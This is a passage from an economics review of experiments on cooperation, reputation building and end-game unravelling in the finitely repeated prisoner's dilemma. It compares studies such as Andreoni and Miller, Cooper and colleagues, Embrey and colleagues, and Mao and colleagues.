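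In Pei's model, a player can erase the record of what she has just done before any later partner sees it. Her record therefore never has to get worse, so she cooperates only if doing so improves it enough to outweigh what she would gain by defecting. A record's value can rise only so far, so she will cooperate only a limited number of times in her life. Players who live long enough therefore defect almost always, however patient they are. Cooperation also fails when lives are short, because players then have too little future to make it worthwhile.

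Some cooperation is possible at intermediate lifespans if b − 1 is greater than ℓ. Pei's example divides players into juniors, who have never cooperated, and seniors, who have cooperated at least once. Seniors always defect, while juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other. A junior accepts being exploited once so that she can exploit juniors later. Since each player cooperates only once, at most 20% of moves are cooperative if players live for five rounds on average, and at most 1% if they live for 100. Longer lives also leave more seniors for each junior, so seniors have fewer chances to exploit juniors, and eventually becoming a senior is no longer worth the initial loss.

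Erasure thus reverses the condition on payoffs. Records of a player's own moves can support cooperation without erasure only if ℓ is greater than b − 1. When erasure is possible, players with the best records have nothing more to gain and always defect, so they can be better off than others only if people cooperate with known defectors. If ℓ is at least b − 1, anyone willing to cooperate with known defectors is also willing to cooperate with everybody else, so a good record brings no advantage. Pei shows that no cooperation then survives in equilibria that remain stable when players have slight private differences in their payoffs.

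## Whether cooperation in experiments is imitation or preference

A selfish player who wants to look cooperative and a player who likes cooperating make the same moves for most of a game, so overall cooperation rates can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, experimenters have to change something that affects how only one type plays. The early experiments changed what players believed about their partners, but this turned out to affect both types.

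### Raising the odds of a tit-for-tat partner

Andreoni and Miller compared four groups, whose members each made 200 choices with b of about 2.67 and ℓ of about 1.33. One group played 20 ten-round games and kept the same partner throughout each game. Another group, the strangers, changed partners after every round. The other two groups also played ten-round games, but a partner had a chance of being a computer playing tit-for-tat, 50% in one group and 0.1% in the other.

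Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) summarise the results in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Cooperation was highest in the group with a 50% chance of meeting the computer and lowest among strangers. The other two groups fell in between and did not differ significantly from each other. By the end of the session, every group except the strangers cooperated more than 60% of the time in round one and more than half the time for at least six rounds, but less than 10% of the time in round ten. Strangers cooperated less than 30% of the time in their last ten rounds.

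One would expect this ordering from selfish players. Suppose a strategic player thinks that every human partner will always defect. She could cooperate until her partner defects, and defect in round ten regardless. If half her partners are tit-for-tat computers, this plan earns her about 5.2 on average, compared with 1.3 for defecting throughout. If only one partner in a thousand is a computer, the plan loses her about 1.3.

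The 0.1% chance is too small to matter by itself, since selfish players need a prior of several per cent to cooperate in a ten-round game with these payoffs. If the people in that group were selfish, they must have suspected that some of their human partners were not. Andreoni and Miller call the tendency to cooperate that people bring to the experiment "homemade altruism", and suggest that players may judge correctly how common it is. In their account, the strangers' cooperation did not decline even after 200 one-round games, so the suspicion was justified.

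But a true conditional cooperator would respond to these treatments in much the same way. She would also cooperate more if half her partners were sure to return cooperation, and less with strangers if she expected them to defect. The very low cooperation in round ten doesn't prove selfishness either, because conditional cooperators also defect when they expect defection. The comparison shows that beliefs about partners affect cooperation, but not why they do.

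The group with ordinary partners also had only 14 members. Embrey and colleagues report a similar difference in a larger experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Roth, in which participants cooperated more in the first round of ten-round games than in one-round games.

Cox and colleagues describe an investment game in which Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had more control over types. One player decided whether to trust another, who could then cooperate or defect. The experimenters randomly chose a small share of second movers and gave them payoffs that made cooperation their best choice. As the end of the game approached, first movers trusted less and second movers defected more, as the reputation equilibrium predicts. The frequencies matched the prediction only if first movers believed that another 17% of second movers would cooperate despite having a reason to defect. Camerer and Weigelt then ran new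 sessions in which every second mover had a reason to defect, and a prediction based on the same 17% fitted those results well.

This is better evidence for the theory than the ordering of Andreoni and Miller's groups, because the estimate came from one set of sessions and was tested on another. But when Neral and Ochs (1992) changed the payoffs in a similar game, players responded in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. A belief that fits play under one set of payoffs may therefore fail to predict play under another.

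Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *Conjecture, Uncertainty, and Cooperation in Prisoners-Dilemma Games*, separately varied the two kinds of doubt that Kreps and colleagues had modelled. Some players had reason to think that their partner might use tit-for-tat, and some were unsure whether defection was dominant for their partner. Each kind of doubt increased cooperation only in fairly limited situations. Players cooperated much more than the models predicted, and more when they were certain of their opponents' payoffs than when they were unsure. These findings are hard to reconcile with a theory in which selfish players cooperate because of doubt, although Embrey and colleagues count the experiment as support for reputation building.

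### Too much cooperation near the end

Cooper and colleagues compared the one-round games played by their 40 students, in which cooperation fell to 22%, with ten-round games played by another 30. Those 30 students first played ten one-round games for practice and then two ten-round games, each with a new partner. Players earned 800 points each for mutual cooperation, 350 each for mutual defection, 1,000 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Each point gave a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning a dollar, so a player who cared only about money had no reason to let her attitude to risk affect her choice.

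Cooperation averaged 52% in the first ten-round game and 57% in the second. Keeping the same partner clearly made a difference, but Cooper and colleagues found that few people played as the reputation equilibrium requires. In the equilibrium they tested, one defection ends cooperation for good, and selfish players always defect in round ten. Only 3 of the 30 pairs met both conditions. Of the 60 individual players' records, 15 were consistent with the equilibrium.

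Cooperation also lasted longer than predicted. The equilibrium predicts a cooperation rate of almost 70% in round one and below 10% by round five, but more than half of players cooperated in each round up to the ninth, and 14 of 60 choices in round ten were cooperative.

Cooperation has to fall so early because a partner's reputation rises only as other selfish players defect. With these payoffs, it must rise from a prior of about 0.6% to 31% before selfish players will cooperate in round nine. In a group of 100 players, this means only one or two selfish players can still be cooperating by then.

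The figure of 3 in 30 is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because it concerns only one equilibrium with one assumed type. If the suspected type plays tit-for-tat, a selfish player may defect and later cooperate again to repair the relationship, which Cooper and colleagues count as a violation. Selfish players may also differ in their priors. Those who thought that at least 31% of partners were conditional cooperators might cooperate until round ten, while pessimists defected from the start. Average cooperation could then stay near one half for nine rounds. But 14 cooperative choices in the last round are still too many for a theory in which every player is actually selfish.

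Altruism alone explains the experiments no better. Suppose that selfish players always defect, and that altruists cooperate in round one and continue only with partners who did the same. For more than half of all players to cooperate in rounds two to nine, more than 70% must be altruists, because an altruist continues only if her partner is one too. But once altruists make up more than about 8% of players, a selfish player gains by imitating them when all the other selfish players defect. With as many altruists as this version needs, selfish players therefore wouldn't all defect, as it assumes they do. It also doesn't explain why cooperation drops in round ten, since two altruists who have cooperated for nine rounds should cooperate again.

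Cooper and colleagues also considered a combined model, in which selfish players build reputations and altruists may cooperate to the end. About 30% of pairs fitted it. The fit improved because this model allows cooperation in the last round, but most pairs still broke its rule that cooperation never resumes after a defection.

### Five altruists out of forty

Cooper and colleagues estimated how many people are altruists from the last ten one-round games, where a selfish player has no reputation to build. They classified players who cooperated more than half the time as altruists and those who cooperated less than half the time as selfish. They counted choices that didn't match a player's type as mistakes. Of the 40 students, 5 were altruists (12.5%), 34 were selfish and one cooperated exactly half the time. On average, selfish players made mistakes 14% of the time and altruists 28%.

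The estimate depends on very few choices. Three of the five altruists cooperated in just six games out of ten. If the rule had required seven, only two students, or 5%, would have qualified. Nine of the selfish players cooperated three times, which is a lot of mistakes for people who always do better by defecting. Some of them may have been conditional cooperators who occasionally expected a stranger to cooperate.

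The estimate also implies that most of the cooperation is error. Altruists, who cooperate 72% of the time, contribute 9 of the 22 percentage points of cooperation. Selfish players contribute about 12 because there are so many more of them.

Cooper and colleagues checked the model against how pairs actually played. It predicted that both players would defect in 60.6% of games and both cooperate in 4.9%, and the actual figures were 62% and 6.5%. This close fit isn't evidence for the division into types. When players meet at random, any model in which they cooperate 22% of the time overall predicts nearly the same figures, since 0.78 × 0.78 is about 0.61 and 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05.

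There may be no single share of altruists that holds for all payoffs. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people play the game once, in one of four versions that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. As that payoff rose, cooperation rose from 23% to 60%. In the notation used here, a higher payoff lowers both b and ℓ, so people with a weaker preference for cooperating may also cooperate. Players also expected more cooperation when the payoff was higher, and conditional cooperators would respond to that. A figure of 12.5% can therefore describe behaviour at one set of payoffs, but we can't infer from it how many people in general are altruists.

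### Cooperating with a computer

Some of this cooperation could come from confusion. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, tested this in a game where each member of a group chooses how much to contribute to a common fund. Some subjects each played in a group where all the other members were computers, and were told that their contributions would not affect the computers' contributions. Contributing therefore could not help another person or influence what the other players did. Comparing these groups with ordinary ones, Houser and Kurzban attributed about half of the cooperation in the ordinary game to confusion.

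Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, used the prisoner's dilemma itself. Their subjects played open-ended games against a computer that they knew followed the grim strategy. This removed both uncertainty about the partner's type and kindness to another person as reasons to cooperate. With b = 2 and ℓ of about 0.33, a player earns the most on average by cooperating throughout if the probability of another round is above one half, and by always defecting if it is below.

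When that probability was 0.1, cooperating throughout was worth about 1.1 and defecting was worth 2. Yet 10% of one group of students, 15% of another and 26% of a group of online workers cooperated in round one. At probabilities of 0.7 and 0.85, where cooperation was better, about a quarter of subjects defected in round one. Only 1–3% of subjects made the best choice every time.

Many mistakes had no plausible strategic purpose. Cooperating with a grim partner after defecting is a pure loss, but between 40% and 54% of subjects did this at least once. Others began by cooperating and then defected partway through, apparently guessing that the game was about to end. In a game between two people, an observer could have taken the return to cooperation for forgiveness and the later defection for betrayal by someone pretending to be cooperative.

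These results make Cooper and colleagues' 14% mistake rate more believable. They don't show that all cooperation in one-round games is error, because an open-ended game with a computer is a different and perhaps more confusing task. They also can't explain why cooperation depends on the partner's past behaviour or falls in the last round. Subjects in Duffy and colleagues' experiment responded to incentives, cooperating far more often when another round was likely, so confusion only partly explains their behaviour.

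### When players know which round is last

A player who stops cooperating in the last round may have been selfish all along, or may expect her partner to stop. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, removed this ambiguity for players who moved second. In each round, the second mover said whether she would cooperate if the first mover cooperated and if he defected. She answered both questions twice, once in case the game continued and once in case the round was the last. The computer then applied the answer that matched the first mover's choice and whether the game continued.

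A second mover doesn't have to guess what the first mover will do, because she makes a separate choice for each move he could make. If she returns his cooperation when the game continues but defects on him in the last round, only the absence of later rounds can explain the difference. Reuben and Suetens call this plan reputation building. They call her plan strong reciprocity if she matches his move whether or not the round is the last.

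The experiment took place at Tilburg University, with b of about 2.57 and ℓ of about 0.71. The game continued after each round with probability 0.6, just below the 0.61 that two players known to be selfish would need to cooperate. The following answers come from 30 players who moved second, with each player counted equally.

| Second mover's plan | If the game continues | In the last round | Share of plans |
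|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defects | Defects | 44% |
| Reputation building | Returns the first mover's move | Defects | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Returns the first mover's move | Returns the first mover's move | 6% |
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | 5% |
| Other plans | Varies | Varies | 13% |

Reputation building accounted for 57% of second movers' cooperative choices, and strong reciprocity for 14%. People mostly kept the same plan from one round to the next, including 62% of reputation builders and 77% of those who always defected. Reuben and Suetens also ran two control treatments, in which players made some or all of their choices in the ordinary way, and found no significant difference in behaviour.

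Mutual cooperation was about 33 percentage points lower in last rounds than in continuing rounds. First movers who expected defection, mostly correctly, caused about 19 points of this drop, and second movers who no longer had later rounds to consider caused about 14. Second movers' reactions to the first movers' extra defections caused less than one point.

First movers had some reason to cooperate even in the last round, because second movers returned cooperation then in 21% of their answers. That share is nearly twice the combined share of strong reciprocity and unconditional cooperation, because some of the "other" plans also include returning cooperation in the last round. One such plan, to defect if the game continued and return cooperation only in the last round, makes little sense for either a selfish player or a reciprocator, so at least some answers were probably mistakes.

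It takes very few cooperative first movers to make reputation building pay. Let α be the share of first movers who cooperate even in the last round as long as the second mover has cooperated before, and suppose that all the others cooperate only while the game continues. With δ as the probability of another round, a selfish second mover does at least as well by building a reputation as by always defecting if

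α ≥ 1 − 1/[b(1 − δ)].

Here the threshold is 2.8%. It is so low because the experimenters chose a δ just below the level at which selfish players can cooperate without any help. With δ = 0.5 and the same payoffs, it would be 22%. In the experiment, expected earnings were 48.0 points for reputation building and 48.1 for always defecting.

This is the clearest evidence that much cooperation is strategic, but it is weaker evidence for the reputation equilibrium. A second mover may cooperate for the sake of future rounds because she expects the first mover to respond, without pretending to be another type. Reuben and Suetens say that they cannot test the precise mixing that Kreps and colleagues' model predicts. They also can't classify first movers' motives, since a first mover's choice depends on what he expects. Each person played only one game, lasting 2.7 rounds on average, so the shares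 describe inexperienced players.

### Partners with nothing left to hide

If selfish players cooperate to hide their selfishness, exposing it should stop them. Cox and colleagues tested this with 264 people at Ohio State University, using Andreoni and Miller's payoffs. Everyone played five ten-round games in which one player moved first and the other responded. They then played five more with new partners. They learned only at the start of this second set that some partners would see how they had played in the first.

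In one treatment, each player saw the other's full record. In the other, only second movers saw a record, so first movers still knew nothing about their partners. A second mover who defects on a cooperator cannot be doing so out of fear of exploitation, because she has already seen his move. Anyone whose record showed such defections in late rounds had revealed that she was not committed to tit-for-tat. Each player also knew what the other had seen, so the doubts about each other's beliefs that Kreps and colleagues described could not sustain cooperation.

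Both first and second movers cooperated slightly more when first movers could see such a record than when second movers' records were hidden, although the standard theory predicts that seeing it will make cooperation collapse. The difference in overall rates was only marginally significant (p = 0.063 and 0.071). The change in first movers was clearer. Of those who had usually defected in the first round of earlier games, 73% usually cooperated in that round once they could see records, compared with 32% when they could not.

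Second movers did not behave as if they had lost anything by being exposed. Of those whose records showed that they had usually defected, or had cooperated at first and then switched to defecting, only 26% usually defected from the start in later games.

First movers still responded to their partners' records. Those who had been trusting before were less willing to cooperate with someone who had usually defected. But distrustful first movers became more willing to cooperate with partners who had cooperated for a while and then defected. They seem to have been encouraged by what the record suggested about how long cooperation would last.

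Cox and colleagues propose a simpler account. Each player plans to follow tit-for-tat up to some round and then defect. She guesses when her partner will stop, without considering what he expects her to do. Suppose a second mover thinks the first mover is equally likely to plan on cooperating for any number of rounds from zero to ten. If he cooperates in round eight, he must plan to stop after eight, nine or ten rounds, so she puts the chance that he will cooperate in round nine at two in three. Cooperating now and exploiting him in the next round is worthwhile if that chance is at least (b − 1)/b, which is 62.5% with these payoffs, so she cooperates in round eight. If he cooperates again in round nine, only two plans remain. The chance that he will cooperate in round ten is then one half, so she defects in round nine.

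Under the same guess, a first mover cooperates for nine rounds. Even if both players think a plan to defect is steadily less likely the later the defection comes, the first mover still cooperates for eight rounds and the second for six. Both can cooperate this long while believing that the other is selfish and just a little slow to defect. Cooperation can increase if a record shows that a partner defects later than expected.

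This model can account for long cooperation between exposed players, but it doesn't explain their initial guesses, and different guesses can produce very different play. Cox and colleagues asked some subjects how long they expected others to cooperate. Subjects gave longer estimates when the records were more cooperative, as one would expect, but the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion.

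Kagel and McGee (2016) have more direct evidence about what players think. In their experiment, each player was a pair of people who discussed every move in private messages that the experimenters could read. Embrey and colleagues report that the teams tried to predict when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier, but did not consider that their opponents might be reasoning the same way. Cox and colleagues report that an earlier version of the study found no sign that teams were trying to pass as an irrational player or were concerned about fairness.

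The team discussions favour simple guessing over deliberate imitation, but a team can protect its reputation without saying so. A remark such as "Let's keep cooperating so they don't defect" would fit either theory. Two teammates who must justify a move to each other may also be less willing than a single player to give kindness as a reason.

### Selfish and cooperative players in the same game

The experiments so far are consistent with both selfish and cooperative motives, and Chakraborty tries to measure them together. Chakraborty compares reputation building by purely selfish players with reputation building by players who also act from altruism, duty or a liking for efficient outcomes. The experiment varies how quickly payoffs shrink from one round to the next, because a selfish player's reason to cooperate depends on how much later rounds are worth.

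Suppose b = 1.5 and every payoff shrinks by three quarters after each round. Even if a selfish player knew that her partner used the grim strategy, cooperating could earn her at most about 1.33 over a long game, compared with 1.5 for defecting at once. Selfish players therefore have no reason to build a reputation, and anyone who cooperates must be confused or have another motive. When payoffs shrink more slowly, selfish players may also cooperate.

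In a 2022 working paper, Chakraborty reports that a preference for efficiency, meaning a high total payoff for the pair, explained the data better than the other unselfish motives, and classifies 40–49% of subjects as selfish. If b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1, a player who cooperates adds 1.5 to the pair's total when her partner cooperates, but only 0.5 when he defects. Someone who cares about the total may therefore look like a conditional cooperator even if she has no wish to reward or punish anyone. This motive would also help explain why Charness and colleagues found more cooperation when mutual cooperation paid more.

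The method can only divide people among the theories it includes. The theories in the working paper also include a form of reciprocity, but not Cox and colleagues' simple guessing, so some people whom the method classifies as efficiency-seeking might be selfish players with mistaken expectations.

Behavior outside the game also suggests that unselfish motives matter most when players have no selfish reason to cooperate. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2013) compared play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with how much people gave away in a dictator game, where one person divides money and the other has no say. More generous people cooperated more, but only when selfish players could not sustain cooperation in equilibrium.

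Estimates of how many people are not simply selfish vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McKelvey and Palfrey, as reported by Cooper and colleagues | Estimated altruists in a game where players take turns to stop or continue | About 5% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Players who cooperated in most of their last ten one-round games | 12.5% |
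| Reuben and Suetens | Second movers' answers that return cooperation in a known last round | 21% |
| Charness and colleagues | People who cooperated in a single one-round game | 23–60% |
| Chakraborty | Subjects not classified as selfish | 51–60% |

The lowest figures come from fitting a model with a small group of altruists to data in which most people usually behave selfishly. The highest come from a model that can assign a weak unselfish motive to someone who often defects. A person who would give up a little to see both players do well might count as selfish in Cooper and colleagues' experiment and as efficiency-seeking in Chakraborty's. The two middle rows count choices whatever their cause, so they include mistakes.

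Even the lower figures are large enough to matter for the reputation theory. If the 12.5% that Cooper and colleagues estimate are mostly conditional cooperators, they exceed the 8% at which imitation becomes profitable for a selfish player even if no other selfish player tries it. Selfish players would then have good reason to cooperate early. That would explain much of the difference in cooperation between one-round and ten-round games, as well as the drop in cooperation at the end. It would not explain why Cox and colleagues' second movers kept their partners' trust after their records had shown that they were selfish.

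## Whether cooperation lasts as players gain experience

People who play many games of known length, each with a new partner, can learn when partners usually start to defect. If everyone then tries to defect one round sooner than the others, cooperation will end earlier in each new game until none is left. This process, called unravelling, has the same result as backward induction, but players reach it through experience. The first experiments to look for it found opposite trends.

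### Opposite trends in two similar experiments

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 ten-round games. The students wrote down their reasons for each move and what they expected their partners to do. From these notes, Selten and Stoecker worked out the round in which each player intended to defect first, recording round 11 for players who never intended to. The average fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th, and it fell in all six groups of players.

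Andreoni and Miller found the reverse. Among their players with ordinary partners, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the twentieth. Neither the payoffs nor the length of the games can explain the difference. The payoffs in Bielefeld (b = 2.7 and ℓ = 1.2) were almost the same as Andreoni and Miller's, and both experiments used ten-round games.

The two studies measured different things, however. Selten and Stoecker counted only games with at least four consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation. Only 3 of 18 pairs did this in the first game, but 16 did in the 13th, where their reported averages start. Andreoni and Miller's average covers every game from the first, when only 36% of players cooperated in round one. By the last game 86% did, and each player who stopped defecting in round one raised the average.

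Suppose that in an early game the first defection comes in round 1 for half of all pairs and in round 10 for the other half, so the average is round 5.5. In a later game, every pair cooperates until round 8. The average has risen to 8, even though the pairs that were already cooperating now stop two rounds sooner.

Selten and Stoecker's figures also have weaknesses. In 198 of 621 cases the partner defected first, so the player's moves didn't reveal her own intention. Her written comments did in 84 of these cases, and Selten and Stoecker estimated it in the other 114. Embrey and colleagues add that the set of players in the average changed from game to game. But the average included at least 16 of the 18 pairs in every game from the 13th on, so changes in the set can't account for a fall of almost two rounds.

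Selten and Stoecker also saw a problem for the reputation theory of Kreps and colleagues. In its equilibrium, selfish players cooperate early and defect late, even in their first game. But the students in Bielefeld had to learn to cooperate, and only afterwards discovered the advantage of defecting near the end of a game.

### Learning to cooperate early and defect late

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the raw data from five studies with 340 subjects, including Andreoni and Miller's. In games of eight or ten rounds, the average first defection came later in subjects' last game than in their first, for all seven sets of payoffs. In games of two or four rounds, it came earlier.

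In all the longer games, players also changed the kind of plan they followed. Beginners often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most came to cooperate as long as their partner did, then defect from a certain round onward whatever the partner had done. We can call that round the player's stopping round. A player with a stopping round of 1 always defects, and one whose stopping round comes after the game ends never defects first. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 29% of play fit a plan of this kind in the first game and 79% in the last.

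A player can look more cooperative as she learns to follow her plan reliably, even if the plan hasn't changed. If she means to stop cooperating in round five but at first often defects earlier, by mistake or to experiment, her first defection will come later on average once she sticks to the plan. Her last cooperative move may come earlier, because she no longer tries to restore cooperation after it has broken down.

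Embrey and colleagues ran their own experiment with 212 students at New York University to see how payoffs and game length affect this process. Each student played 20 or 30 games with changing partners. The payoffs were either easy (b = 2 and ℓ of about 1.42) or hard (b = 4 and ℓ of about 2.83), and games lasted four or eight rounds.

They also calculated how risky it was to start cooperating in each version. Their measure is the chance π of meeting a grim partner at which playing grim and always defecting earn the same. It has the same form as the threshold for two patient players in an open-ended game, with the number of rounds, T, in place of 1/(1 − δ):

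π = ℓ/(T + ℓ − b).

The higher this figure, the more a player must trust her partner before grim is worth playing. A selfish player could do even better by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, so the figure measures risk rather than the exact belief at which she should start to cooperate.

| Game | Trust needed | Round-one cooperation, games 1–15 | Round-one cooperation, games 16–30 | Average first defection, games 16–30 |
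|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, four rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | Round 1.3 |
| Hard, eight rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | Round 3.1 |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | Round 1.7 |
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | Round 5.3 |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle rows, the easy four-round game and the hard eight-round game, had the same risk. In the first 15 games, the two versions had the same rate of early cooperation. Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in long games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. If so, the eight-round game should have produced more early cooperation, since it requires four more steps of reasoning. The 12-point gap in later games was not statistically significant, but with only three sessions of each version, the study could have missed a moderate effect of length.

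In the easy eight-round game, the average first defection came in round 5.3 in both halves of the experiment, but behavior still changed with experience. Cooperation rose in round one and fell from 9% to 3% in the last round. Among pairs who both cooperated in round one, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

Andreoni and Miller's data show the same pattern. Cooperation in the last round fell quickly. In each of the rounds just before the last, cooperation rose at first, then fell once it had become rare in the following round. Cooperation in the first round was still rising when the experiment ended after 20 games. Their players thus seem to have learned in the same two ways as Selten and Stoecker's, but the two kinds of learning combined differently in each study's average.

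The speed of this learning depends on the setting. Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Roth in which players learned more slowly to cooperate in early rounds and to defect in late ones when chance partly determined the payoff from each move. Cooperation unravelled faster among Kagel and McGee's two-person teams than among individuals, but some of it remained.

### Where the decline might end

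Thirty games are too few to show whether cooperation would eventually disappear, so Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning model for each student. In the model, a student starts with beliefs about which plans her partners use and revises them after each game. She tends to choose the plan that would earn her the most given those beliefs, but she sometimes chooses another or makes a mistake in carrying out her choice. Her options include tit-for-tat and a version of it that begins by defecting, so the model doesn't assume that students use stopping rounds or that cooperation unravels.

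Embrey and colleagues then simulated 100,000 sessions for each version of the game. In three versions, average cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the easy eight-round game, round-one cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience, but by the 1,000th game cooperation had fallen to about 20% in round four and 9% in round five. Cooperation was still falling slightly, and Embrey and colleagues accept that it might level off above zero.

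The payoffs mattered more than differences between the students. When students from the easy eight-round game played with the hard payoffs in the simulation, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. Removing the most cooperative 20% or 40% of students had a limited effect. This is weak evidence about whether committed cooperators slow unravelling, because the test didn't single them out. It ranked students by how often they would still cooperate with a partner who always defects. That ranking can't separate a player who plans to stop cooperating in round three from one who would never defect first, since both cooperate with such a partner exactly once per game.

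In Selten and Stoecker's simpler learning model, a small change in how often players adjust their plans can determine whether cooperation lasts. Each player plans a round in which to stop cooperating. She may move it one round earlier if her partner defects first or if both defect at once. If she defects first, she may move it one round later, since her partner might have cooperated for longer. Suppose players move earlier 10% of the time after defecting together, and later 50% of the time after defecting first. In a very large population that starts out fully cooperative, the result then depends on how often players move earlier after a partner defects first. If they do so 35.5% of the time, nearly everyone ends up stopping in one of the last three rounds, but at 35.6%, nearly everyone ends up stopping in one of the first three.

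In a small population, the same model eventually leads to complete defection. The latest stopping round can only get earlier, because nobody meets a partner who cooperates beyond it. But the proof requires every player to be willing to stop cooperating earlier, and three of the 35 students in Bielefeld on principle never intended to defect first. Selten and Stoecker left open whether the decline would continue to zero.

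### Four hundred games in a month

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, followed the same players for much longer. They recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In daily sessions on 20 consecutive weekdays, participants played 20 ten-round games with b = 2 and ℓ = 1, changing partners after every game. The 94 people who completed at least 18 sessions played 375 games on average and earned about $107.

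Mao and colleagues found that play at first unravelled as it had in shorter experiments. Cooperation in rounds nine and ten fell for several days, and the first defection came earlier in the game. From about the seventh day, they could no longer detect a significant change from one day to the next. Overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout.

Between 15% and 20% of games ended without any defection, which can happen only if neither player is willing to defect first. Partners were matched at random, so a rate of 16% implies that about 40% of players were unwilling to defect first (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

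Mao and colleagues also classified each player directly. They compared her moves in every game with eleven plans, one for each stopping round from 1 to 10 and one for cooperating through round ten unless the partner defects first. One game often fits more than one plan. For instance, if her partner defects in round eight, a player who meant to stop in round nine makes the same moves as one who would never have defected first. Mao and colleagues therefore also gave weight to her recent games, and when two plans fitted equally well, they chose the one with a stopping round.

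By this method, 36 of the 94 players were conditional cooperators in at least 80% of their games from day 7 to day 20. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators. In a survey at the end, 38 players said they had deliberately cooperated as long as their partner did and had resisted defecting first. Thirty-three of them were among the 36 resilient cooperators, so the classification agrees closely with the players' own accounts.

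The 36 resilient players earned significantly less than the others on every day after the first, though low earnings don't remove anyone from the population in an experiment. Some people who had started the same way gave up. One wrote that, after being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds, they began defecting in the last round, then in the ninth, and finally in the eighth. A single session would therefore have overstated how many people are resilient.

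### How a minority can hold the others in place

Mao and colleagues attribute the levelling off to what the other 60% learned. A player gains by defecting before their partner does, but a player who defects too soon loses several rounds of cooperation with anyone who would have cooperated to the end.

With their payoffs, a selfish player does better to stop cooperating in round eight than in round ten if 40% of partners are resilient and the rest all stop in round nine. If she stops in round eight, she earns 7 from mutual cooperation and then 2 by defecting, for a total of 9 with either kind of partner. If she waits until round ten, she earns 11 from a resilient partner and 7 from one who stops in round nine, which averages 8.6.

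If the others have already moved their first defection to round seven, she gains instead by cooperating for longer. Stopping in round six earns her 7, while waiting until round ten earns 11 from a resilient partner and 5 from the others, an average of 7.4. The incentives to defect earlier and to cooperate longer balance near round eight. After the first week, the players who weren't resilient first defected in round 8.2 on average.

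Mao and colleagues tested the idea by simulating 100 players. Resilient cooperators never changed their plan, while the others learned from their past partners and tended to choose the plan they expected to earn most. With no resilient cooperators, players stopped cooperating earlier and earlier, reaching round one within 400 games. When 40% of players were resilient cooperators, the stopping round levelled off after 100 to 150 games, and cooperation in the last three rounds then held steady for at least 4,000 games.

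The share of resilient cooperators needed to prevent complete unravelling was about 10%. In the reputation theory, selfish players will not defect throughout if the share of conditional cooperators is above ℓ/(ℓ + T − 1), which is also 10% in these games. If the share is only just above this level, they may still defect quite early. The more resilient cooperators there are, the longer the others cooperate.

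The same formula helps reconcile these results with the earlier ones. It gives about 12% for Selten and Stoecker's payoffs, and their three principled students made up 9% of the players. For the easy eight-round game it gives 17%. Last-round cooperation in the later games of that experiment was 3%, which is consistent with at most about 17% resilient cooperators, since 0.17 × 0.17 is about 0.03. The true share was probably lower, because some of those choices must have been mistakes. Cooperation could therefore have been declining toward zero in both groups of students while remaining stable among Mao and colleagues' players, who included far more people unwilling to defect first.

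### Why there were so many resilient cooperators

The payoffs in Mao and colleagues' experiment were only slightly more favourable to cooperation than those in the easy eight-round game, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The participants had also agreed in advance to play every weekday for a month, and people who accept such a commitment may be more patient or more cooperative than most. More than 80% of the participants cooperated in round one on the first day, compared with the 40% to 60% that Mao and colleagues regard as typical. Dropouts seem to have mattered less, since the 19 players who left had cooperated at similar rates to those who stayed.

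Participants may also have realised that they would meet the same people again. They played in two groups of just over 50, so each met the same partner roughly seven or eight times, without knowing who it was. A counter in the virtual waiting room gave them an idea of the group's size. In a group that small, even a selfish player might avoid defecting first for fear of spreading defection. Some players said in the survey that cooperating was rational because the experiment was so long. The players who kept cooperating might not have done so among real strangers. Selten and Stoecker's students also met each partner several times, but the experimenters had led them to believe that they would never meet the same partner twice.

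All the participants faced the same payoffs, so the 40% may not hold under different ones. If defecting against a cooperator earned more, players would give up more by cooperating in the last round, and some resilient players might then defect.

### Telling a stable level from a slow decline

Mao and colleagues compared each day with the next, which can miss a small daily change even if it adds up over two weeks. Their data do rule out a rapid decline. If defection had continued to start one round earlier every ten games, as in the easy eight-round game, cooperation would have disappeared long before the end of the 280 games played from day 7 to day 20. A decline of a tenth of a round per week would be much harder to detect. A stricter test would compare day 7 directly with day 20 and estimate the largest trend consistent with the data.

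Cooperation kept unravelling during each session but partly recovered overnight, which the simulation also fails to reproduce. Cooperation in round nine was about 17 percentage points higher in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before, and in round ten it was about 14 points higher. Simulated cooperation levels off without any breaks, so the simulation may match the observed level for the wrong reason. An experiment with the same number of games but fewer, longer sessions could show whether cooperation depends on the breaks.

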